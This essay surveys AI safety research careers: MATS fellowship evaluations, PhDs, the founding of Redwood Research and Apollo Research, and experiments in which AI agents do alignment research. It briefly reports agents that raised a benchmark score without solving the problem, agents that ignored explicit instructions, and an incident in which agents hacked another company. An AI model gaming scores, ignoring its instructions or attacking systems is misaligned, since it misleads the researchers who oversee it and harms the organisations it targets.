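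MATS already has mentors rate fellows, which gives some idea of how well this might work. According to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but not independence. The four ratings also tend to move together. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying score accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation. This may be because strong fellows are good at everything, or because mentors form one overall impression and base every rating on it.

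Adding a box for independence could give employers the same overall impression with a different label. Mentors would do better to describe specific decisions, such as who proposed the research question, what the fellow chose to drop, and which mistakes the fellow noticed before the mentor did.

### Are fellows getting better or worse?

In an online argument in late 2025, MATS said it had raised its bar with every program for four years, citing mentors' ratings, fellows' later jobs and coding test scores. A critic replied that the typical fellow had clearly got worse over the last few programs, and that by the end half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

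MATS thought this was wrong. Someone who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 thought it was somewhat true, although most of the fellows they knew were very concerned about the risk. They guessed that quality had slipped slightly, with fewer deeply impressive people in the later group but also fewer hopeless ones.

The evidence MATS cited is weaker than it sounds. In the 2026 analysis, mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four programs from summer 2024 to early 2026. This doesn't prove that the quality of fellows stayed the same, because different mentors rated different fellows, and a mentor who has come to expect more will give a better fellow the same 7. When the critic suggested that more mentors now care mainly about machine learning skill, MATS largely agreed and regarded the change as a good thing.

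Coding scores are good at predicting who gets in. A randomly chosen accepted applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Among people who got in, however, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings in three consecutive programs. Coding may still matter, because anyone who gets in with a weak score probably has some other strength that makes up for it. But higher scores alone don't show that the fellows are better researchers. The analysis recommended giving the test less weight, and MATS still uses a coding assessment that takes three to five hours.

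Placements mostly show what employers want, and employers have mainly wanted iterators. Both sides could therefore be right, since MATS may be getting better at producing strong experimenters while the share of its fellows who could set an agenda falls.

MATS itself says roughly this. It thinks the share of fellows who seem like connectors has fallen, while their number has generally risen because the program has grown. To use invented figures, if the program grew from 30 fellows to 120 and the share of connectors fell from 20 percent to 10 percent, their number would double from six to twelve, though someone who met the fellows would notice the lower share. The early programs could still have done more good if, as another participant in the argument suspected, they produced more people at the very top.

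The critic's complaint is serious for anyone training leads, because Kidd himself thinks a lead needs their own view of how AI could cause harm. A contributor can do excellent work on the monitoring project while relying on the lead's view. But a lead who doesn't have one can't choose well between monitors and her other two ideas, and can only ask which would make the better paper.

MATS has tried workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy, but few fellows took much interest. Many of its mentors believe people can pick up strategy and research taste on the job. That might be true on a team where the lead explains their choices, but someone who spends three years running other people's experiments may never need to learn them.

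The fellowship's structure also favors experiments. Mentors want their projects finished, so they choose people who can finish them. Fellows want a visible result, which helps them get the extension and their next job. One mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety. It produced only some blog posts, but he credited it with nudging him towards deeper thought later on. He has started choosing fellows who would be happy to do the same. An applicant with no technical background replied that mentors like this were very hard to find.

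### What a PhD offers instead

A PhD gives people more time to think. It commonly takes four to six years, while MATS lasts at most about 15 months including the extension. Many PhD supervisors also let students work on whatever they like. If each project takes four months, a student who chooses all their own projects has about 15 chances in five years to find out whether they chose well. A fellow who does only the 12-week MATS program gets one chance, with a lot of help.

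Nanda has no PhD and told 80,000 Hours, laughing, that the most important reason for his early success was not having wasted five years on one. He more carefully advises treating a PhD as a place to learn and leaving when something better comes along. If a student gets a research job at a serious organization and expects it to go better than the PhD, the PhD has already served its purpose. Students can often easily take a year's leave first, which makes the decision less final.

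Nanda gives the example of Josh Engels, who had done excellent interpretability research as a PhD student. Nanda was already convinced of his ability and persuaded him to leave a few years early to join Google DeepMind. Nanda admits he is very biased about whether this was the right decision, since he was the one hiring. But his reasoning fits his view that labs value a good paper wherever the researcher wrote it, and that a PhD from a prestigious group mainly makes people more likely to read it.

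But Nanda also thinks the field needs more people who can start new agendas, and that PhDs are often better than industry jobs for learning how. Some researchers he respects call this a crucial reason to do a PhD. Students get plenty of freedom and little support, and Nanda thinks having to work out what to do on their own can be one of the best ways to learn. Industry managers are less willing to give junior people that freedom, but their teams usually offer more compute, bigger projects and better engineering training.

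The same freedom makes many students miserable. Nanda knows people who loved their PhDs and others who had a terrible time, and he has heard of supervisors who delay students' graduation to keep their labor. A student whose supervisor is too busy to meet also gets less of the quick feedback that Kidd considers so useful, and learns less from choosing 15 projects if nobody helps them understand why the first five failed.

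Neither route gives people much practice at running a project with several others or helping them develop. A PhD student may guide a younger one, and MATS fellows often work in pairs, but both are mainly responsible for their own research. Either could get a little of this practice early by taking on a junior collaborator for one project.

Nanda's two pieces of advice are compatible because the value of leaving early depends on who will choose the questions in the new job. If the team will let students propose and run their own projects, with a good lead to criticize the plans, they lose little by leaving early. If it wants them to carry out somebody else's agenda, they will become better engineers and earn more, but will give up most of their practice at choosing problems. Nanda thinks this varies more from team to team than between universities and companies, so a student should ask the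 team's newest members what they are working on and whose idea it was.

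## Leading by founding an organization: Redwood Research and Apollo Research

Unlike a PhD student or a MATS fellow, someone who founds a research organization has to run projects with several people from the start, while raising money, hiring staff and answering to a board. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, grew quickly, shrank to two researchers and then recovered. Apollo Research, a younger organization that tests AI models, has kept growing. The evidence is uneven, because Redwood's leaders have discussed their mistakes at length, while information about Apollo comes mostly from its own announcements and its founder's writing.

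### Doubling every six months

In mid-2021, Buck Shlegeris and several colleagues dropped another project to start experimental alignment research. Shlegeris had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He became chief technology officer of the new organization, Redwood Research, and Nate Thomas became chief executive. By October, Redwood had ten staff and aimed to become a lab that did a lot of alignment work.

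Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who joined around the end of that year, describe what happened next in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, which they recorded in mid-2025. Redwood planned to double its technical staff every six months, a plan Shlegeris now calls "ambitious and foolish." Funding seemed plentiful, talented people were getting interested in AI safety, and Redwood's leaders thought they would soon be better than others at managing a lot of research.

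The table compares that plan with the number of researchers Redwood actually had. The actual figures come from different people, who didn't all count the same way.

| Date | If the staff had kept doubling | Actual research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | 6 | 6 or 7 |
| January 2022 | 12 | About 12 |
| Mid-2022 | 24 | About 20, including interns |
| Early 2023 | 48 | About 10, including people on trial |
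| End of 2023 | 192 | 4 |

If an organization doubles every six months, at least half its staff always have less than six months' experience there, and it quickly needs new managers. The plan implied 96 staff by mid-2023. If each manager lets an organization take on 5 to 10 people, as one author of MATS's 2024 report estimated, Redwood would have needed roughly 10 to 20 managers by then. The original six couldn't have filled those posts even if they had all given up research.

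Redwood was well funded early on. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave it $10 million in 2021, when it had almost no track record, and another $10 million in 2022. About a third of Redwood's funding paid for Constellation, an office it ran for several organizations. Redwood also taught a three-week machine learning bootcamp for about 40 people in December 2021. So within its first year, the team was doing research, running an office and training people for the rest of the field.

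### Choosing projects too early

Redwood's first project was to build a classifier that would reliably stop a language model from continuing a story in a way that involved someone getting injured. Everyone worked on it for about six months, and then four people carried on. A major conference accepted the paper, but Shlegeris thinks it had little influence. Redwood's first announcement overstated the results, and the team published a correction after people complained. Shlegeris says he felt pressure to look competent because Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits.

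He now thinks the team should have assumed that its first paper of this kind would be bad and picked something that would take one month, so that its beginner's mistakes would have wasted less time. Instead, in late 2021 the team decided, prematurely in his view, that the project had gone well, and split its staff between continuing it and starting on interpretability.

Shlegeris wanted to do interpretability partly because he was good at inventing mathematical concepts, but the work turned out to need another skill more. He thinks he and Greenblatt are better at reasoning about how AI development might go and finding useful safety measures that nobody else is likely to take. An employer might have noticed the mismatch and given him different work, whereas a founder who misjudges their own strengths can hire a whole team to work on the wrong thing.

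Around December 2022, Shlegeris was running a training program in interpretability when the participants took a week off. He spent the week walking around the empty classroom, wondering whether the subject deserved so much effort, and became much more pessimistic about it. Outside critics later estimated that the program had 30 to 50 junior people.

When Redwood changed research direction, it had to consider whether it still needed the people it had hired for the old one. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later lost confidence in a research direction too, but the company's survival didn't depend on what the team did next.

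### How Redwood shrank

Many of the people who left Redwood had always been temporary. Others left because they were excited about interpretability and Redwood no longer was, and everyone on the original project left because it wasn't going well. Shlegeris says leaving was often partly their choice and partly his. Some researchers moved to a new project in 2023, but Greenblatt recalls that its main problem was confusion about the underlying ideas, which extra people didn't solve.

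Late that year, Redwood's leaders seriously considered closing it and joining AI companies, where they thought they could put their latest work into practice. Their interest in hiring declined, as did other people's interest in joining. Greenblatt remembers that when staff asked how secure their jobs were, they were told "Not at all." Eventually only he and Shlegeris were left doing the research.

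Kidd blamed the earlier departures partly on a lack of research managers, and Thomas made a similar point in the spring of 2023, in reply to a long published critique. He called growing too fast Redwood's most important error. He said it had strained leaders with little management experience and contributed to some people having an unexpectedly bad time there. He had thought that waiting for a clearer research plan would mean learning more slowly and giving fewer people a chance to contribute.

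But Redwood was also short of research leadership. A good people manager could have handled the departures better and given people more warning, but couldn't have made interpretability look promising again or worked out what the confused project in 2023 should be testing. Hiring more managers in 2022 might even have let Redwood grow further before its leaders realized they didn't want to continue the work.

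The critics, who had talked to current and former staff, said Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers and had produced little for its money. They thought the first project's failure was predictable, since hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing to make classifiers robust against deliberate attacks. They also reported dismissals with little warning and work trials of up to four months. Redwood's leaders disagreed with parts of the critique, including a claim that they didn't prioritize work culture.

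Jacob Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, thought the critics were judging the research unfairly, because any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects. He thought the team had picked a good problem but taken too long to find out that its approach wouldn't work. After the first paper, the team spent several months on simpler versions before stopping, and he thought it should have reached that point in one or two months. He agreed that knowing the existing research better would have saved some time.

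### Rebuilding from two researchers

Redwood did some of its best-known work when it was smallest. Two or three people finished the main paper of 2023 in about four months. A follow-up took 16 or 17 months. People joined and left during that time, and for part of it only one person worked on the project full-time. Greenblatt thinks projects go faster when a few people take responsibility for everything. Shlegeris adds that they were lucky with the first paper because a suitable set of test problems already existed, whereas they had to build one for the second. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the first paper was faster because the team was small.

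By mid-2025 Redwood had 12 full-time employees and planned to grow slightly over the next six months. This time it was hiring for work its leaders had already tried. MATS's *Redwood Research* lists 11 of Redwood's staff as mentors, so the organization now has at least that many people. Shlegeris is now chief executive and Greenblatt is chief scientist. One of the other nine leads a team and another is a senior member of technical staff, so people below the top two now provide some of the direction.

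Redwood is still a nonprofit. It does research and advises AI companies and governments, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. Greenblatt still does investigations himself. In August 2026, he and two METR staff published a report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Marius Hobbhahn's route to Apollo

Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo in May 2023, while he was still writing his PhD thesis on making a branch of machine learning faster. The only earlier job on his CV is a part-time research fellowship at Epoch, which studies trends in AI. He had also done some independent AI safety research. Prospect's *Can we make AI safe* describes him at 27, running Apollo from a co-working space in east London.

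A few months after founding Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2023) argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that other people should do the same. He acknowledged that he was biased. His main reason was that existing organizations weren't growing fast enough to employ all the capable people who wanted to join. He thought the applicants in Apollo's hiring round at the time could alone staff a handful of new organizations.

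Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure counted people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one added those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He had no solid method and asked somebody to do the estimate properly. One reader of his essay, an experienced machine learning engineer who had led a team, had spent a year and a half being rejected by alignment organizations. The engineer later reported that the discussion had led to a good job.

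That spring, Kidd had argued that the field couldn't add many teams without more research leads. Hobbhahn thought people could learn to lead by doing it. He knew many people who had never led research but who he thought could direct three to ten others. He expected them to make plenty of mistakes at first. He also thought they didn't need an original agenda, since they could spend a year repeating and extending other people's experiments, or doing projects that established organizations wanted to hand over.

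He also thought little would be lost if an organization failed, because most of the people involved would otherwise not be working on AI safety, and they could take what they had learned somewhere else. He suggested starting with two to five people for six months and disbanding if it didn't work. He proposed funding groups of up to five for a year at $100,000 to $300,000 a person, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a full group. Redwood's first $10 million would have paid for six to 20 full groups.

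Hobbhahn regarded Redwood as mostly a success because, even on the least favorable view, it had trained a lot of talented researchers. That is a reasonable way for a funder to judge it, but someone who moved to Berkeley for a job that disappeared a year later might consider the failure more serious.

Funders also have limited time. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy replied that she was the only person there who mainly funded technical safety research. New organizations, especially those with young, inexperienced founders, often brought complications that academic grants didn't. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to retrain or do a PhD.

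### Apollo in 2026

Apollo now looks much more like a company than like the small groups Hobbhahn recommended. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and opened an office in San Francisco. It divides its staff into science, governance, monitoring and product, infrastructure and security, and operations, with separate groups for leadership and for directors and advisers. This suggests a staff well above the ten people Hobbhahn thought a new lead could direct.

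Hobbhahn has handed over some of his job to Chris Akin, the chief operating officer, and Charlotte Stix, the chief governance officer. But at the end of 2025, he was still leading the team that tests models as well as running the company, according to MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*. He also still posts about research, including two pieces in autumn 2026 on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies.

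Apollo has published less about how it manages people. In his 2023 essay, Hobbhahn said Apollo had written internal guides to hiring, management, culture and the research process, and offered to share them under some conditions. In a later year-end hiring post, Apollo announced vacancies on every team, including its first job in Washington and its first legal and compliance manager. Several candidates had said in interviews that Apollo's written description of its culture persuaded them to apply. Written guidance helps a founder delegate because new managers can make many decisions without asking. But it doesn't show how well they make those decisions, and Apollo's staff haven't given a public account as frank as Redwood's.

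### Money, hiring and a board

A lead inside a large lab may have to argue for computing time, but somebody else makes sure the lab can pay its staff. Shlegeris has to think about both. In the podcast he discusses spending $1 million on a dataset, a substantial part of Redwood's money. He thought a staff member could save $500,000 with two weeks of full-time work, but this would delay the research. Greenblatt was more inclined to pay the full price and save the time. Shlegeris said that he might just be "a coward" and that his friends at Open Philanthropy thought he worried too much about money.

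Apollo also earns income by testing new models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, it also makes Watcher, a product that lets companies monitor their AI coding agents. In 2023, Hobbhahn suggested that founders consider investors as well as donors, since many companies would pay to understand what their models were doing. He warned that investors would eventually expect a product and that founders should first check that both sides wanted the same thing. A founder who takes this route has to decide how to divide staff time between serving customers and doing research that no customer will buy.

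Founders also have to persuade people to leave good jobs. Shlegeris would have liked to recruit certain researchers from Anthropic, but in 2025 he wasn't confident enough that they should move. Greenblatt pointed out that many chief executives recruit well because they are wildly overconfident. Researchers learn to state their doubts, so an honest pitch from one can sound weak. (The two of them named Nanda as someone who manages to be both persuasive and honest.)

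A founder usually has a board instead of a boss. In 2021 Redwood's board consisted of Thomas, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed one of its first projects, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder. The 2023 critics worried that ties like these made it hard for the funder to judge Redwood objectively. One reader replied that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible. Karnofsky and Cotra both warned Thomas more than once about growing too fast, but he went ahead and doubled the team, which a contributor probably could not have done against a manager's repeated warnings.

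All this takes time away from research, and the two organizations dealt with it differently. When Redwood was at its smallest, Thomas did most of the work that wasn't research, which left Shlegeris and Greenblatt free to work on projects. Apollo appointed executives while Hobbhahn kept a research team. Researchers who want to found an organization but dislike administration could look for a co-founder who doesn't mind it.

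### Does the field undervalue founders?

In late 2025, Kidd argued online that people in AI safety give founders too little status compared with researchers and writers. He acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest, since he runs an organization himself. By his figures, applications to be a MATS fellow were growing 80% a year, while the number of people employed in safety research was growing only 25% a year. At that rate, the field would be about six times larger after eight years. Kidd wanted it to be 10 to 100 times larger in that time, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year.

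Founders help by creating jobs for other people. One supporter of this argument reasoned that if a good researcher turns down a job at an existing organization, somebody almost as good will probably take it, but if a founder decides not to start an organization, its jobs may never exist. Kidd wanted funders to invite proposals for new organizations, and career advisers to present founding one as a normal option.

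Nanda agreed that the field needs more good founders but didn't want to encourage junior people to become founders. A founder constantly has to judge what is most worth doing, has no mentor to defer to, and often gets no clear sign when a judgment is wrong. He thought this was true even for someone joining an established line of research, and that most attempts to start interpretability organizations would fail. He generally recommended getting some experience in the field first. An inexperienced founder could work with an experienced one, but Nanda struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

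Someone asked Nanda whether Apollo had started with anyone he would call highly experienced. It is a good question, but Hobbhahn's CV alone isn't enough to answer it, since he had co-founders. Redwood fits Nanda's argument better, because its leaders had little experience managing research and took more than a year to learn that they had chosen badly. But both organizations survived, and founders of organizations that closed are less likely to have published their recollections.

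Experience might not have been enough for Redwood either. It nearly recruited both Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, and Shlegeris thinks a larger Redwood would have worked much better with either of them. Greenblatt doubts this, at least for Perez, because Perez knew less in 2022 than he does now. Perez would also have had to insist on the views that later proved right and keep quiet about the others.

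Another participant in the 2025 argument distinguished people who want to build an army of researchers from "reluctant founders," who see work that needs doing and hire others because they can't do it all themselves. The participant was more skeptical of the first group, because an AI safety nonprofit has no market to show that it is doing badly. Its feedback comes mainly from funders and AI companies, and both may like work that doesn't make AI much safer. Redwood has been close to both models. In 2021 it set a staffing target before it knew what most of the staff would do, and after 2023 it hired people to extend work that two researchers had already begun.

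Several people also warned that founders can multiply effort on the wrong problem. One had spent two years helping to recruit people for alignment research at workshops. The participant this person most clearly influenced arrived with little interest in AI safety, left planning to work on it, and a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. The recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done more good than harm. A founder who hires 20 people has more say over what they work on than a recruiter does, but if the founder chooses the wrong problem, all 20 may spend years on it.

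## When AI agents do the contributor's work

A lead can now get a lot of experiments done without hiring 20 people. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers gave an open alignment problem to nine AI agents, which made far more progress in five days than two of the researchers had made in seven. Only a few experiments have tested agents as alignment researchers, and Anthropic, which sells the models behind the agents, ran the most successful ones. The evidence on how agents will affect research careers is weaker, because it consists mostly of employers' forecasts.

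### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The question stands in for the problem people may later face of supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

The researchers first turned this question into something an agent could work on. They chose a measure of success called performance gap recovered:

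(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The "best possible score" is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model scores 60, the best possible score is 80, and the strong model reaches 65 by learning from the weak model's answers, it has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap, or 0.25.

They also picked two small open models that take less than two hours to train, so the agents could try many ideas. They built three sets of questions: which of two chatbot replies people prefer, whether a math solution is right, and whether a piece of code is right. In the coding set, they made right and wrong answers equally common at each level of difficulty so that a model couldn't score well just by estimating how hard a question was.

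Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat questions, and the best one recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same questions. Each proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and posted its findings to a shared forum. After five days and a combined 800 hours, they had recovered 0.97 of it. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

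The comparison favors the agents in several ways. Anthropic describes the agents' work as five further days, starting from the human result. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The researchers also adapted published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their score as often as they liked. Some agents raised the score without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Even so, two more weeks of human tuning would probably not have closed most of the remaining gap.

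The agents' methods didn't always work on other tasks and models. The best one also did well on the math and coding questions. A second method worked for math but failed for code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code. The researchers then tried another successful method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also noticed that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

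### Competing with 28 researchers

Anthropic's August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner), used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and covered more problems. Teams of five agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, such as deceiving users or caving in to their mistaken beliefs. The agents tried to improve scores on several public tests at once, and the researchers kept one more test hidden to check whether the improvements generalized. They did not generalize when the agents worked on only one test.

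For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Each had published on the problem and could spend up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably helped. Yueh-Han and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent used about $4 an hour of model time.

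They also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose where to begin. The two groups did about equally well. In the April experiment, by contrast, agents with assigned directions improved faster and ended with a higher score. Those directions were deliberately vague and mainly helped by stopping all nine agents from crowding into a few approaches. In the August runs, each human idea was a specific method, and every agent could already read a shared survey of the literature. A lead's favorite method may therefore add little when agents can quickly try many others.

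In another part of the follow-up, which was closer to production, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours they raised its score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The agents were trying to raise this score, so the gain may overstate how much safer the model became.

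### Which of a lead's abilities the agents showed

The agents made many of a good contributor's decisions once somebody had chosen the question and how to score the results. They did worse when the April team made them follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could organize their own work, they ran a small test of an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run, much as Steinhardt advises.

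The agents did less of the lead's job. People did most of the scoping by choosing the question, the score, the models and the data. The agents could coordinate through their forum, but in April they needed people to spread them across different directions. They had no junior colleagues to develop.

Wen and colleagues question whether agents need research taste at all for this kind of problem, or just a wide range of ideas. Some invented numbers show why. A researcher with good taste has ideas that each work 30 percent of the time, and has time to try three. A team of agents has ideas that work only 5 percent of the time, but can try 60. If the attempts are independent, the chances of at least one success are:

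Researcher: 1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent

Agents: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95 percent

The agents win despite much worse taste, but only because they can use a score to see which idea worked. The lead in the invented monitoring project couldn't have used such a score to decide whether to study monitors or one of her other two ideas. She also couldn't have tried 60 research questions at four months each. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting to designing good tests, which is a lead's work.

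### Questions without a score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Their evidence on open-ended research comes from an experiment all three worked on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One was about controlling a language model's persona, and the other about detecting when a model's input data differs from its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

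The original papers' authors reviewed both results and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But the agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem by themselves, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The agents had also started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own.

The agents made poor decisions after that. One planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because it had shown some basic positive results. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers told them that a draft had serious flaws, they added caveats instead of reconsidering the approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

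A new researcher might make the same mistakes, and a mentor would probably have asked on the second day what had happened to the other two methods. Kirgis and colleagues didn't give a junior researcher the same six days, so we don't know how one would have done unsupervised. The original authors had spent months on their questions, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches.

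A second run of one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Fable 5. Two questions are too few to show how large the gap is, and one round of tests can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in this debate, which could have influenced the study.

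That essay also explains why slow decisions would limit the benefit of fast agents. Suppose a 16-week project consists of 12 weeks of experiments and four weeks of deciding what to do. If agents make the experiments a hundred times faster, the project takes:

12 / 100 + 4 = 4.12 weeks

The whole project is only about four times faster, and nearly all the remaining time is the lead's.

### Testing models for research taste

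Other researchers have tried to measure taste without asking a model to run a whole project. In the test most relevant to alignment, Baig and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Fable 5 did best, agreeing with experienced researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, and most models' results were hard to distinguish from chance.

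The test was easier for people than most real choices, because it included only pairs on which researchers felt strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. It also measured agreement with researchers, who may all be wrong about which project would succeed. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, when the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted it.

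Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models the results of a machine learning paper and two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and the other from a similar paper. They showed each pair in both orders, and the models chose the authors' option both times in 45 to 67.5 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Ten people, who saw each pair in only one order, chose the authors' option 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the human figure suggests that the authors' choice often wasn't obvious.

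In the largest of these studies, *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come up with the ideas that researchers go on to pursue. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using papers published up to 2025, then compared the proposals with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18 percent as well as those papers matched one another. They matched much more often on which problems to study than on how to study them. Reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI rated the proposals' expected success at 50 out of 100, compared with 71 for the human papers.

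Matching other researchers' ideas isn't the same as having good taste. Llama 4 Scout, the model whose ideas matched best, also got the lowest ratings from reviewers. Most of the models were small or cheap, and none was a lab's strongest, so the results are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

The models in *IdeaTaste* were weak at choosing approaches, while Anthropic's agents were very good at it, but Anthropic's agents could run an approach, see the score and try again. The models in *IdeaTaste* had to commit to a plan without running anything, which is closer to what a lead does when choosing a four-month project.

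### What employers expected, and whom they hire

The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers gained much more from coding agents than juniors did. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is poorly designed and tells the agent what to fix. Juniors often accept the code uncritically and build on it, and somebody later has to rewrite the result.

Organizations expected that they would need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They thought research taste, strategic judgment, and the ability to work with people and direct AI systems would matter more. Most of the technical organizations also expected connectors, who originate research agendas, to become more valuable within two years. In a later discussion, the interviews' author said that labs still wanted iterators but were starting to look for ones with exceptional taste or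 some of a connector's skills.

A reader asked how well the employers' forecasts from 2024 had held up. MATS hadn't formally checked. The author thought the three types of researcher were still useful but that the emphasis was shifting, and suggested looking again in two years.

Hiring in late 2026 fits these forecasts only loosely. In October, *Current openings* from the UK government's AI Security Institute listed eight openings, including an engineering lead, a workstream lead for alignment, a senior software engineer, and an invitation for potential research directors to express interest. Several others were general invitations without a specific vacancy. The list leans towards senior roles, but it comes from one employer on one day, and government teams may have hired this way before agents were capable.

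Newcomers could still find ways in. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, listed funded programs in November, most of which said applicants needed neither a PhD nor publications. The directory had just added an Anthropic residency for established technical leaders. It can't show whether junior hiring has fallen, because it selects programs for outsiders and a place on a program isn't a job. Google DeepMind's safety team was also still advertising for research engineers in July.

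Some selection processes already test judgment directly. About 394 applicants to MATS's summer 2026 program completed an exercise assessing a hypothetical research direction, according to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. One possible result was "Cheated," for applicants who had misused AI tools.

None of this is enough to confirm or reject the forecasts. Their earliest deadline is late 2027, and nobody has published a count of junior and senior vacancies across the field.

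### How juniors would learn to lead

Employers want people who can recognize when an agent's work is bad. Those people mostly learned this by writing code and running experiments themselves, which is the work agents are taking over.

Until now, a junior has been useful to an employer while learning, because somebody had to run the experiments. If an agent can run them for $22 an hour, the employer has to decide whether training a junior is worthwhile for its own sake. Training takes up scarce supervisor time, and the junior may then leave for another organization. Employers would then have another reason to hire only experienced people, which would later worsen the shortage of supervisors.

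Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening in alignment research, but the monitoring project shows what people could lose. The contributor who distrusted the first week's steep drop had personally pasted in the sabotage and knew what was odd about it. Someone who had only seen an agent's graph might have believed the drop was real.

There is also a good case that agents will help juniors become leads sooner. Contributors usually get little practice at choosing what to study, but a junior who directs agents has to make more of a lead's decisions from the start. The proposals for Anthropic's fellows allow up to $15,000 of computing a month. At the April experiment's rate, that would pay for about 680 agent-hours, roughly what four full-time people work in a month.

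The junior could also finish about 12 projects a year instead of three if each took 4.12 weeks instead of 16. That would give them about 12 chances a year to see how a choice turned out. But agents can't speed up the slowest feedback, which is about whether the question mattered. And someone who accepts bad output uncritically could finish 12 bad projects in a year and learn very little.

How much juniors learn depends heavily on whether an experienced person criticizes their choices. Agents could free some of a lead's time for this by taking over routine work, or they could produce so many results that the lead has even less time for people. A lead who wants juniors to learn could have them run the first version of an important experiment by hand, then give the repetitions to agents.

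Agents also create a new kind of training material for junior researchers. In the August study, agents wrote a short paper describing each of 1,601 methods before they trained the model, and couldn't change it after seeing the result. A junior researcher could read some of these papers, predict which methods would work, and check the scores the same afternoon. That would be much quicker than waiting for their own projects to finish, but it would only train them to judge approaches to questions somebody else had chosen.

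### Directing agents and supervising people

Some habits of a good supervisor work with agents too. The April agents did best with a clear goal, a broad direction and the freedom to choose their own steps. They did much worse when Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas for them in advance, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work. A lead who hands a contributor a detailed list of tasks can cause the same problem.

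Agents also seem to need help deciding which criticism matters. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the flaws that human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among lots of minor complaints. The agents treated all the criticisms as similarly important. A lead could have told them to fix the data first and ignore the rest for now.

Correcting an agent has less lasting benefit than correcting a person. A contributor who learns to look for a rival explanation may do it for the rest of their career and teach it to others. In the August study, the agent began every attempt in a new session and relied on a file of notes about what it had tried before. The agents in the study of open-ended research ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how many pages to write.

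Agents are easier to direct in other ways. A lead can stop an agent's project without depriving anyone of a first paper, and can give five agents the same problem without worrying about who gets credit. Agents don't need promotions, references or help finding their next job.

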